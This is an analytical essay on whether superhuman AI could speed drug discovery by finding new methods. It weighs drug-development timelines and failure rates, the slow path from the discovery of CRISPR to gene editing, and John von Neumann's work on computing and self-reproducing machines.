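# Would superhuman intelligence speed drug discovery by finding methods no current scientist would think of?

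## How a drug is found and tested, and how the question arose

Drug discovery is the search for substances that can treat a disease. Drug development is the testing that follows, first in cells and animals and then in people, until a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell the substance as a medicine. Together they usually take more than ten years, and most candidates fail. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. People who work on drugs have argued about that prediction ever since, including about where the speed would come from.

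A commenter raised the question unusually directly in response to Ruxandra Teslo's February 2026 essay, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Teslo, who holds a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to reform clinical trials, was responding to an interview in which Amodei guessed that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She argued that a better drug does not by itself make its trial run faster. The commenter, writing on the site of the essay's publisher, Asimov Press, objected that she had the wrong kind of AI in mind. Programs that propose drug candidates already exist, the commenter wrote, but Anthropic is trying to build a system at least as smart as the best researchers, and such a system might create much faster ways of getting data. The commenter suggested very accurate simulations, organs grown in the laboratory from a patient's own cells,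 or things nobody has thought of yet. If researchers could perfect a cure in a test system that gives answers 100 times faster than a clinical trial, and be 99% certain that the result would carry over to people, the commenter argued, then the trials themselves "might only take a couple years".

A second commenter asked whether John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to invent the digital computer, was a better drug discoverer than a middling pharmaceutical scientist of today, and answered no, writing, "For some things, intelligence does not suffice." The first commenter replied that even if von Neumann had been mediocre at finding drugs with the techniques of his time, he would have found better techniques that a great pharmaceutical scientist would have missed, and these would have led to more drugs. The first commenter expected the same of an AI as smart as von Neumann, given enough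 computing power, and thought that people who ask only how intelligence helps with today's techniques overlook this. But the commenter conceded that such an AI may be far off, that simulations and grown organs might disappoint, and that regulation might lag.

The claim is about methods, meaning general procedures for finding, choosing or testing drugs, such as gene editing or a new laboratory test, rather than individual drugs or results. How much a new method could help depends on where the existing process is slow and where drug candidates fail.

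### From target to approval

Suppose researchers want to develop a tablet for osteoporosis, a progressive loss of bone that mostly affects women after menopause and makes fractures more likely. They start by choosing a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on, and settle on a protein that bone-dissolving cells need. Making this choice is mostly thinking. They read, compare genetic and laboratory findings, and argue about causes, though the findings themselves came from earlier experiments that took time.

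Next, chemists look for a molecule that blocks the protein. They screen large collections of compounds, model others on a computer, make the most promising ones, test them on cells, then alter them and test them again. A program may propose a molecule quickly, but someone still has to make it, and growing cells or letting a reaction finish can take days or weeks, as Amodei points out.

A promising molecule then goes through preclinical tests for safety and effect. Researchers run these tests on preclinical models, which are cell cultures, animals or simulations used to predict what a drug will do in people. One model for osteoporosis is a rat without ovaries, which loses bone much as women do after menopause. Teslo considers it an unusually good model. A model is good if it has high predictive validity, meaning that its results closely match results in patients. Researchers often express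 predictive validity as a correlation. If they gave twenty bone drugs to rats and to women, and the drugs that saved the most bone in the rats also saved the most in the women, the correlation would be close to 1. It would be about 0 if the rat results didn't help predict the women's. Researchers spend most of this stage waiting, because a rat has to lose bone, or keep it, before anyone can measure the difference.

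Trials in people come in three phases. In Phase I, a few dozen people take the tablet so doctors can learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. Phase II enrolls up to several hundred people with the disease, according to the FDA. In Phase III, a much larger group takes either the new drug or a comparison treatment. Teslo distinguishes the early trials, which are mainly for learning how the drug and the disease behave, from Phase III, which is mainly for confirming that the treatment works.

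Women with osteoporosis want a drug to prevent broken bones, so a trial can judge it by fractures. A fracture is a clinical endpoint, an outcome that affects how patients feel or live. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so Phase III trials in this disease typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to record enough of them. Bone density, which a scan can measure, changes earlier. A trial that relied on it instead of fractures would be using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurable sign that stands in for the clinical one. This saves time if the sign predicts the outcome. Another commenter in the Asimov Press thread feared that companies would end up advertising effectiveness that nobody had checked if they relied on surrogate endpoints.

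Each of these tests is part of a feedback loop in which researchers try something, see the result and choose what to try next. Amodei estimates that getting a result takes roughly days or weeks in cells, months or more in animals, and often years in people. A chemist who learns from cells can correct a mistake within a month, while a researcher who could learn only from fractures, at three to five years a round, would get two or three corrections in a decade.

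### Time, failures and money

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated averages for each step from trial contracts, FDA records and published studies, mostly for 2000 to 2018. The table sets them beside success rates for 2014 to 2023 from the data company Citeline, which its parent company published in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

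| Step | Patients per trial | Months until the next step starts | Share that moves on (Sertkaya and colleagues) | Share that moves on (Norstella) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical tests | – | 31.2 | 68.0% | – |
| Phase I | 51 | 16.6 | 60.2% | 47% |
| Phase II | 235 | 27.2 | 35.9% | 28% |
| Phase III | 630 | 25.9 | 65.5% | 55% |
| FDA review | – | 16.2 (to approval) | 88.3% | 92% |

The months are counted from the start of one step to the start of the next because the steps overlap. Phase I lasts almost 28 months on average, but Phase II begins about 17 months after Phase I starts. The path from the first preclinical test to approval takes 117 months, or almost ten years, and about seven of those years come after the first human volunteer takes the drug. This total doesn't include the search for the molecule. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an estimate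 of 4.5 years for discovery and about 14 years for the whole path, while The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives about six years for discovery alone.

More recent figures for the human part are longer. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by the research company IQVIA, puts the median for 2025 at ten years. Its sample and method differ from those of Sertkaya and colleagues, so we can't treat the whole gap between seven and ten years as a slowdown. But IQVIA's own series does show a recent slowdown. Its figures were 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to an IQVIA executive's article in *Applied Clinical Trials*, "Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success" (2026).

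Most drug candidates never reach the market. By Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, about 60 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I go on to Phase II, 22 to Phase III and 14 to the regulator, and 12 or 13 reach the market. Of drugs that enter preclinical testing, 8.5% reach the market, ranging from 4.1% for cancer drugs to 17.8% for drugs against blood disorders. Multiplying the Citeline rates gives only 6.7% from Phase I. Teslo's figure of about 10% is between these two Phase I estimates and is the one usually given. Chancellor (2024) traces it to a 2014 article that arrived at 10.4%.

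Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that Citeline's data cover 10,954 programmes, each pairing one drug with one disease. A drug that fails in two diseases and succeeds in a third therefore adds two failures and one success. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) also criticises earlier estimates for covering short periods and for biases in how they link one phase to the next. "Roughly one in ten" seems a fair summary, as long as it isn't read as a precise percentage.

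In *Need for NAMs* (2026), Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues gathered 32 publications on drugs in clinical trials since 1963 and found average failure rates between about 80% and 91% in every decade, with the 2010s no better than the 1960s. They attribute about 77% of the failures to biological reasons, chiefly that the drug did not work well enough or was not safe, and the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. They conclude that preclinical models predict too little. Several of them disclose that they belong to organisations that promote or sell alternatives to animal testing. A critic named Groenen proposed other explanations for the failures, including poor trial design decisions and the economics of the industry. In *Six decades of evidence* (2026), the researchers replied that the evidence does not establish these explanations and denied having claimed a single cause.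 The failure rates are better supported than the conclusion about preclinical models, since they agree with other counts.

Failure and delay both add to the cost of a new drug. A company spends an average of $172.7 million, in 2018 dollars, on a drug that succeeds, including studies after approval. To account for failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divide the cost of each step by the chance that a drug at that step will reach the market. For example, preclinical work on one candidate costs $11.8 million, but only 8.5% of candidates reach the market, so the preclinical cost per approved drug is about $139 million. Over all steps, this brings the total to $515.8 million. They account for delay by including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 11% a year, which adds more than $360 million and brings the total to $879.3 million.

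Some of the waiting in drug development is for biology, as with the rats and the fractures, but a good deal of it is organisational. The time it takes to enrol patients in a trial rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). During those gaps no patient is taking the drug, because managers are deciding whether to continue or a team isn't ready. The FDA's 16-month review is largely intellectual work, since officials spend most of it reading and judging documents, but rules fix much of the procedure. A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process however fast the others become, and it can be a different step for different drugs.

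Speed can mean time per drug, which is how long one drug takes to go from idea to approval, or drugs per year, which is how many are approved annually. The two don't always improve together. In 2025, clinical development got slower, yet companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide, more than the year before. Success rates can also change independently of development time. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that they stayed level across the industry while development slowed.

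### What "superhuman" means

The first commenter in the thread set the bar at a system at least as smart as the best researchers, and later at von Neumann's level. In this dispute, superhuman intelligence means an AI system that is better than the best human researchers at the thinking parts of science: choosing targets, designing molecules and experiments, interpreting results, and inventing methods. The definition doesn't specify how much better, which may matter a great deal.

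Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology and programming. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, and it can work unsupervised on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people and control laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He adds, as part of the definition, that the physical world may respond too slowly for the copies to use their speed.

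He used the same definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which says such systems might arrive within one to two years. Fortune (2026) reported his image of a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. He does not assume a mind far more capable than that. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes him telling the journalist Ross Douthat that, for some purposes, he doubts a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses.

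Powerful AI combines better thinking, faster thinking and a very large number of thinkers, and each could affect the osteoporosis tablet differently. Better thinking might find a target that everyone else had missed, or a replacement for the rat. Faster thinking shortens the steps that consist of thought. The number of copies matters most for how many drugs are produced per year, because a million copies could work on a million different molecules at once, if somebody has the laboratories and patients to test what they propose.

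## The argument that intelligence finds new methods

The first commenter in the Asimov Press thread expected a very intelligent AI to bring more drugs by finding better methods. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Better methods of finding, choosing or testing drugs exist than any now in use.
2. What delays their discovery is mainly a lack of insight, rather than a lack of data, equipment or money.
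3. A superhuman intelligence would have the insight sooner than human scientists would.
4. The new methods would yield more drugs, or yield them sooner, even though cells, animals and patients are slow to give results.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. For example, an AI might invent an excellent replacement for the rat model of osteoporosis, but regulators might still ask for three to five years of fracture data.

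Calculations about drug failures show how much a better method would be worth, which matters for premises 1 and 4. Von Neumann's career is a small test of whether unusual insight brings new methods sooner (premises 2 and 3), and the record of AI systems in biology is a more direct test of premise 3. The length of experiments and clinical trials matters most for premise 4, but it also matters for premise 2 because insight alone can't produce a method that takes years of trial and error to get right.

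In premise 4, "more" means more drugs per year and "sooner" means less time per drug. The commenter expected both gains, but a new method could bring one without much of the other. Suppose a better way of choosing targets raised the share of drugs that get through trials from one in ten to one in five. Companies testing the same number of drugs would bring out twice as many a year, but each would take as long as before. If instead a laboratory test replaced the rat test and gave results in a week, osteoporosis drugs would reach patients months earlier, but the number approved each year would hardly change if companies could still afford only so many Phase III trials.

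### Whether the claim is trivial

Someone who uses machine learning to look for new chemicals could object that a lack of better algorithms rarely holds up the work. More often an instrument is faulty, or nobody has collected the right data. A defender of the argument might reply that a truly intelligent system would also work out what was wrong with the instrument, order the missing data and advise the managers on which company to buy. But if "intelligence" covers everything that anyone in a company does well, then it is always the bottleneck, and the claim that more of it would bring more drugs is trivially true.

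We can avoid this problem by fixing the meaning in advance and then asking what would happen if intelligence improved while everything else stayed the same. Amodei borrows a term from economics and calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and a science that has run out of data may gain little from better thinkers. His example is particle physics, where very ingenious theorists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The claim about drugs could also be false, so it isn't trivial.

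Amodei uses "intelligence" broadly. He complains that sceptical biologists picture AI as a tool for analysing data, which can't produce more data or better data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that also designs and runs experiments and invents new ways to measure things. Even this broad meaning excludes how fast cells grow, how much money a laboratory has and how many patients volunteer for a trial. The claim has content as long as its defenders consistently exclude those things. Because Amodei is talking about something that does far more than predict, a company's disappointment with a prediction program is only weak evidence against him.

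### What counts as a new method

A good scientist can get more out of an existing method. A chemist working on the osteoporosis tablet might make a better choice of which molecule to make next, or notice something in the rat results that others had missed. Inventing a method goes further. For example, somebody might grow bone from a patient's own cells and test the tablet on that. A regulator can also save time by changing what evidence it requires, for instance by approving the tablet on bone density without waiting for fracture data.

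The argument is about invention, and the other two kinds of improvement have limits. A chemist can learn only so much about women from the rat results, however carefully she reads them, because rats and women differ. Changing the standard of evidence can save years without anyone learning anything new about the drug, but it depends on officials, courts and voters. In the Asimov Press thread, one participant was willing to accept that some drugs in a field wouldn't work especially well if more drugs came out overall. Another replied that this would need a lot of social change, because many laws exist to stop companies from selling products that don't work, and wondered whether patients could still sue over the side effects of a drug that did nothing for them.

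The kinds overlap in practice. Relying on bone density to predict fractures is a decision, but it depends on the discovery that bone density does predict them. The first commenter imagines a miracle drug that leaves every patient healthy by every available measure within a few months. This would involve both, because a new method would find the drug and the size of its effect would then persuade people to accept a shorter trial.

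### What "no current scientist would think of" means

A method "no current scientist would think of" could be one that nobody has thought of yet but somebody eventually will. It could also be one that a few people have thought of but a typical scientist would never consider. Or it could be one that no person would ever find unaided.

The argument holds even if AI finds only methods that people would eventually have found themselves. If an AI found in 2030 a method that people would otherwise have found in 2060, patients would have the resulting drugs decades earlier. The comparison with von Neumann also concerns methods within human reach, because he was human. Amodei's tenfold forecast is likewise about progress that human biologists would eventually have made. Methods beyond human reach would be a bonus, though regulators might be slow to trust a test that nobody could follow.

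Neglected methods support this argument less than they seem to. Amodei notes that a lack of support from other scientists often delays promising work for years, and he cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. In such cases, someone already has the insight but lacks funding and other scientists' confidence. A million AI copies could help by giving every neglected idea a fair reading, but that takes patience more than brilliance, and someone would still have to pay for the experiments.

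### Whether better methods exist

The weak form of premise 1, that better laboratory methods remain to be found, is very hard to deny. Laboratory methods have improved for as long as laboratories have existed, and it would be strange if they had just reached their peak. The stronger claim, that some undiscovered methods would bring many more drugs, is less certain, especially since companies got fewer new drugs per dollar over decades in which their laboratory methods improved enormously.

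Drug trials have tested few of the possible targets, which is one sign that the present search is far from the best possible. In *The Clinical Trials Puzzle*, Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023) took 356,403 trials from a public register, covering 1975 to 2020, and matched the drugs in them to the proteins they act on. Over 96% of the trials were of targets that earlier trials had tested. Together, the trials covered 12% of human proteins, or 22% of those that a drug could plausibly act on. Vasan and colleagues estimate that testing all 10,648 of these druggable proteins would take 170 years at the current pace.

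The 96% figure understates how often the industry tries new targets. Half of the trials tested only previously approved drugs, and repeat trials of any drug raise the share because a target counts as new only the first time it is tested. Of the 339 drugs that first entered trials between 2011 and 2020, 88 (about a quarter) had a new target. The count of targets also includes proteins that a drug affects only indirectly. Four proteins that mostly break drugs down or carry them around the body appear in 66% of the trials, though Vasan and colleagues report that their results hold when they count only the intended targets.

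Even so, the search seems to be narrowing. About 99 new drugs a year entered trials in the early 2000s, compared with about 33 a year in the 2010s. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets* (2026) reports that around 100 new targets were tested each year before the pandemic and 30 in 2024. Vasan and colleagues' figure for new targets was already well below 100 in the 2010s, so the two counts differ on when the decline happened, but both show one.

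Vasan and colleagues found that a protein that ten drugs already target has eight times the odds of becoming the target of another drug as a protein that no drug targets. When companies do try a new protein, it is usually one that physically interacts with a well-studied one. In the researchers' simulations, companies that roughly kept to present habits tested 1,121 targets. Companies that nearly always chose untested proteins, mostly ones that interact with tested proteins, tested 4,055, of which 3,922 were new. The simulation counts targets tested rather than drugs that work, so the gain in medicines could be much smaller.

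A rule for choosing targets is a method, so this is some support for premise 1. But it is an awkward example for the argument as a whole, because the companies don't lack insight. They know the other proteins exist, but trials are expensive, and a drug that resembles one that works, or at least one that doesn't kill people, is less risky. Rinesi, discussing the study in a newsletter, considers this reasonable for each company and disastrous for humanity. A superhuman adviser to a single company might well recommend the same caution.

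The advice would change if the adviser could predict which untested proteins were worth testing. Rinesi thinks such choices could be improved. Working out which experiment would yield the most information for its cost can be as hard as analysing the results, and most organisations that use AI invest too little in it.

### Whether insight is what is missing

Amodei gives the longest defense of premise 2 in the thread. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or changing them precisely, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing and optogenetics, a technique that makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them.

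He gives three reasons for thinking that cleverer scientists would make such discoveries more often. Very few researchers make them, and often the same people do it repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. The successful projects were often small, or were afterthoughts that looked unpromising, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money. He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could work on many at once.

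Amodei offers this as a guess, informed by his experience as a biologist. But he illustrates the second reason with CRISPR, whose history is documented well enough to check. He says scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

### CRISPR from 1987 to 2012

CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A bacterium stores short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between identical repeats in its own DNA. It copies the spacers into RNA, a related molecule, and the RNA guides a cutting protein to any DNA with a matching sequence. Researchers can make the protein cut a gene of their choice by supplying a different guide RNA.

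Yoshizumi Ishino came across the repeats in 1987 while sequencing a gene of the gut bacterium *E. coli* for another purpose. Sequencing that stretch accurately took several months, but a laboratory can now do it in a day. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, recall that nothing else in the sequence databases of the time looked like it. They think it was hardly possible to predict what the repeats did, because so little sequence data existed, especially from viruses and other mobile pieces of DNA.

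Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and described them in 1993. He later noticed that they resembled Ishino's sequence and reasoned that a structure shared by such distant organisms must do something important. This early insight didn't tell him what the repeats were for. His university had hardly any money or laboratory space for him, so he turned to computer analysis, and by 2000 he had found the repeats in 20 different microbes. Researchers proposed that the repeats regulated genes or repaired DNA, among other ideas, but one guess after another proved wrong. "Nothing worked," he says of this period in Nautilus' *The Unbearable Weirdness of CRISPR*.

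In August 2003 Mojica compared some spacers with the public databases. Lander relates in *The Heroes of CRISPR* that Mojica's earlier searches had failed, but the databases had kept growing, and this time a spacer matched a virus that infects *E. coli*. The strain carrying that spacer resisted the virus. By the end of the week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. In the interview *Crazy About CRISPR*, Mojica similarly says that he often ran the search and that this was the first time it found a match. He had been asking a good question for some time, but he could not answer it until the databases contained the matching sequences.

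Mojica already had the insight and the data, but his paper took another 18 months to publish. Four journals rejected it, two of them without sending it to reviewers, before a fifth published it in February 2005. Meanwhile, a French military laboratory had reached much the same conclusion from plague bacteria collected in Vietnam in the 1960s. Four journals rejected that paper too, and it came out in March 2005. A third group published later that year.

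The experimental proof came from Danisco, a food company that wanted to protect its yogurt and cheese cultures from viruses. Funding was not a major obstacle, and the company's scientists already had many sequences from their bacteria and the viruses that attacked them, according to Explore Biology's *CRISPR-Cas*. They exposed bacteria to a virus and found that the survivors had picked up new spacers from it. Adding or removing a spacer changed which viruses the bacteria could resist, as they reported in *CRISPR Provides Acquired Resistance Against Viruses in Prokaryotes* (2007).

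In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer, at Northwestern University, showed that CRISPR works by cutting DNA. They also predicted in print that it could be very useful if it worked outside bacteria, and applied for a patent that covered gene editing. They eventually abandoned the application, which had too little experimental support. So the idea of editing genes with CRISPR appeared about three years after biologists could first read what CRISPR was for, rather than 25.

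Finding the parts and making them work together took four more years. A group in Quebec worked out exactly where the protein Cas9 cuts, because they happened to have a strain in which the cutting was slow enough to observe. Emmanuelle Charpentier had noticed a promising region near the repeats in a computer search, but couldn't follow it up without direct information about the RNA it produced. She and Jörg Vogel then used a new generation of sequencing machines to catalogue the microbe's RNA, and in 2011 they reported a small RNA molecule that the system can't work without. A better instrument had again made the discovery possible. In 2012 two teams, one led by Virginijus Siksnys in Vilnius and the other by Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, showed in test tubes that Cas9 would cut DNA wherever a custom-made guide directed it.

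Slow thinking therefore accounts for less than half of Amodei's 25 years. Until 2003 the main obstacle was a shortage of sequence data, which became plentiful only after the automated sequencing machines of the 1990s. Journals then delayed Mojica by another year and a half. From 2005 to 2012 only a handful of groups were working on CRISPR, and more or better researchers could surely have gone faster.

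A defender of premise 2 could reply that a superhuman scientist in 1995 wouldn't have waited for the databases to grow. It could have suspected that the spacers came from viruses and asked somebody to sequence a few viruses that infect the same microbes. That seems possible and would have saved several years, but the scientist would first have had to recognize that this puzzle was worth investigating.

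### Hindsight, survivors and famous names

That was harder than it looks in hindsight. None of the early CRISPR researchers was trying to edit genomes or even to study human disease, and Lander considers this unpredictability the most important lesson of the story. Even in September 2012, experts had good reason to doubt that the system would work in mammals, because attempts to transfer other simple bacterial systems had failed. Four months later, Feng Zhang, at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, published a demonstration in human and mouse cells. An AI would need either better judgement about which oddities to pursue or the means to pursue them all. Amodei's millions of copies might be able to pursue them all where the work needs only a computer and public data, as Mojica's search did.

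The small, unpromising projects Amodei cites all succeeded, and few people write histories of the ones that failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20 small projects and one in five large projects led to a major method. If there were more than four times as many small projects as large ones, they would still supply most of the successes, even though money would quadruple a project's chances. Small projects can also depend on large ones. In 2003, Mojica needed little more than a word processor and an internet connection, but only because other people had already paid to fill the databases he used.

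The evidence is mixed on whether the same few people make discoveries repeatedly. Lander credits CRISPR to a dozen or so scientists in 12 cities, several of whom were under 30 when they did their most important work. But Zhang, one of those scientists, had earlier helped develop optogenetics, so he contributed to two of the discoveries on Amodei's list. Lander and Zhang both worked at the Broad Institute, which is a reason to be cautious about how Lander divides the credit, though less so about his dates.

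Skill could explain a record like Zhang's, but so could reputation. A scientist with one success finds it easier to get money, attract good students and have papers considered by journals, and each of these makes a second success more likely. Vasan and colleagues found much the same process among proteins. Mètode's *The Nobel Prize that went by* attributes Mojica's rejections to journals that would not accept such a claim from a researcher at such an unknown place. In April 2012 the journal *Cell* rejected Siksnys's paper in six days without outside review, and another journal published it in September. Charpentier and Doudna, who was already world-renowned, submitted theirs to *Science* in June, and the journal published it 20 days later. The papers and journals were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but these outcomes are what one would expect if reputation helps.

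The near-ties are harder to explain with premise 2. Three groups worked out the function of CRISPR at about the same time, and two showed programmable cutting within months of each other. When that happens, it is most likely because the data and tools have just become good enough and several people are clever enough to use them. A far cleverer scientist with the same data and tools might have beaten the others by only a few months.

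To gain years, it would also have had to produce the data and tools sooner. Amodei expects powerful AI to do this. He thinks other limits would hold it back at first, but that it would gradually find ways around them, for example by building instruments to collect missing data or by learning from cells what researchers now have to learn from live animals. This makes premise 2 more plausible, but the premise then depends on how long it takes to build and check the new instruments, and much of that work happens outside a computer.

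## What the comparison with John von Neumann shows

The two commenters in the Asimov Press thread drew opposite lessons from the career of John von Neumann (1903–1957). The sceptic dismissed him as a drug discoverer. The other replied that computing has since helped with countless drugs, and guessed that medicine would be at least a few years behind without him.

The sceptic's version is weaker than it sounds because it compares von Neumann with a middling pharmaceutical scientist of today, who has about seventy years of methods that von Neumann never saw. If the middling scientist does better because of better tools, then tools matter a great deal, as the other commenter argued. Von Neumann also never tried to find a drug. He worked on quantum physics, economics, computing and weapons, so his not discovering a medicine is hardly evidence that he couldn't have.

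The other version depends on two historical claims: that von Neumann brought computing forward, and that computing then brought drugs.

### His part in the computer

During the Second World War, a team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer. It contained almost 18,000 bulky, unreliable vacuum tubes, and its operators set up each new problem with cables and switches. ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, were already developing a successor, EDVAC, when von Neumann joined them, according to the American Philosophical Society's *The first stored program for a computer*. In 1945 he wrote up the new design as the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*.

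*Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, explains that the design appealed to engineers largely because it was simple. EDVAC would keep its program and data in one large electronic memory, perform one operation at a time, and use a few general-purpose parts where ENIAC had many special ones. EDSAC, which Cambridge University built along these lines, needed only about 3,000 tubes.

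People still argue about how much of the design was von Neumann's own. Eckert had invented the cheap memory that made it practical, and members of the team later said that the draft set out the group's ideas under von Neumann's name alone. Without him, the team would still have had the memory and at least part of the plan. But Harvard, Bell Labs and IBM were still planning machines that used relays, which are electrically operated mechanical switches, and read their instructions from paper tape. The draft gave others a clear model to copy, and by 1946 several groups were building computers based on it, according to *Engineering the Miracle of the ENIAC*, a sequel to the article by Haigh and colleagues.

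It seems plausible that fast computers would have arrived one to three years later without von Neumann, though nobody can test this. A delay of a decade is hard to believe, because many capable groups wanted a fast computer.

The dates also show that having the idea was a small part of the work. Von Neumann wrote the draft within months of joining the team. A small test machine in Manchester ran its first program in June 1948, EDSAC followed in May 1949, and EDVAC was not ready until 1952. Haigh and colleagues report that a team's success depended largely on getting its memory devices to work reliably. EDVAC also lost time because staff left for civilian jobs after the war.

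Von Neumann's other major contribution to computing was to the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer by running many random trials. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recovering from an illness, wondered how often a game of solitaire could be won. The exact calculation was too hard, so he thought of playing 100 games and counting the wins. He took the idea to von Neumann, who wrote out the first version for an electronic computer in March 1947 (Eckhardt 1987, *The Monte Carlo Method*).

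Von Neumann's version followed individual neutrons through a nuclear weapon. At each step, random numbers determined how far a neutron travelled and what happened when it hit an atom. He estimated that ENIAC could follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each in about five hours. The method needs a fast machine because halving its error takes four times as many trials. He also worked out how to make random numbers follow a desired curve, by picking random points in a box around the curve and keeping those below it.

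Summerscales (2023), in *Hitting the Jackpot*, credits two more physicists, Robert Richtmyer and Nick Metropolis, with developing the method. It now has many uses, including simulating molecules in chemistry. Los Alamos was already applying it to weapons in 1947. A new method can spread that quickly when researchers can test it by calculation.

### A theory of reproduction that biologists ignored

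Von Neumann thought about biology too. In November 1946 he wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener that studying the brain with the methods of neurology was like studying the computer ENIAC with no instrument smaller than two feet across and nothing gentler than a fire hose. He suggested starting with viruses, which are far simpler than the brain and whose basic property is that they reproduce. Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* describes how this led von Neumann to ask what any machine would need to reproduce itself.

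The difficulty is that such a machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, and the plan would then have to include the plan. Von Neumann presented his solution at a symposium in Pasadena in September 1948. It has three parts:

- Machine A builds any object from a description of it.
- Machine B copies any description without interpreting it.
- Controller C tells B to make two copies of the description, tells A to build the object using up one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new object.

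If the description covers A, B and C together, the result is a new A, B and C with its own description attached. B copies the description, so it doesn't have to contain itself.

Cells do something very similar. They read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata* reprints the passage, in which he adds that random changes to the description would resemble mutations, which usually kill but sometimes produce offspring with altered traits. He said this more than four years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

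The physicist Erwin Schrödinger got this point wrong in his 1944 book *What Is Life?*, where he described chromosomes as both the plan and the builder. The biologist Sydney Brenner, who later won a Nobel Prize, explains the mistake in Web of Stories' *John von Neumann and the history of DNA and self-replication*. Chromosomes contain a description of the machinery that carries out the plan, but not the machinery itself. Brenner thought von Neumann had made this distinction perfectly clear.

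Yet in Web of Stories' *Automata akin to living cells*, Brenner says the theory "had no impact at all", which he attributes to the cultural gap between biologists and mathematicians. The chemist Linus Pauling attended the symposium and later tried to solve the structure of DNA, but didn't connect it with the theory. Watson and Crick didn't know about von Neumann's work. Brenner read the paper in early 1952 and made the connection only when he saw the DNA model. Schrödinger's book had more influence despite its error, and both Watson and Crick acknowledged it.

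Culture is only part of the explanation, because some biologists did take an interest. In 1955 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg exchanged several letters with von Neumann. Lamm reports that Lederberg wanted to know which parts of a cell corresponded to the parts of the machine, and how simple molecules could have combined to store information. The theory couldn't answer either question. The neurophysiologist John Eccles called it a caricature of reproduction, because it assumed that some genius had already designed the machine and written its instructions. Von Neumann had shown one way reproduction could work, but finding out how cells do it took chemistry and experiments.

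Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines was almost entirely his own work, according to *From Idea to Reality*, but it had no obvious effect on medicine. The computer had an enormous effect, but other people were close to building it. His career therefore doesn't provide the best kind of example for the commenter's argument, which would be a method important to drug discovery that nobody else was close to finding.

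### From an early computer to a drug

One way computers can aid drug discovery is by helping to work out the shapes of proteins. If chemists know the shape of a target protein, they can design a molecule to fit it. They can find the shape by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein, a technique based on ideas that Lawrence Bragg developed in 1912, according to Project Syndicate. But a protein has thousands of atoms, so the calculations are very long.

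The biochemist John Kendrew began using EDSAC for these calculations in 1951, according to the University of Illinois. He and his colleagues published the structure of myoglobin, a protein in muscle, in 1958. They also needed Max Perutz's technique of adding heavy atoms to protein crystals as reference points, and enough myoglobin. Richards writes in *Painting the Protein Atomic, 1961* that Kendrew failed several times to extract enough from horse meat before he succeeded with sperm whales.

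Dorzolamide, a treatment for glaucoma, was one of the first medicines that chemists used computers to design from the structure of a target. The FDA approved it in December 1994. That was 49 years after von Neumann's draft, 43 years after Kendrew started using EDSAC and 36 years after the myoglobin structure.

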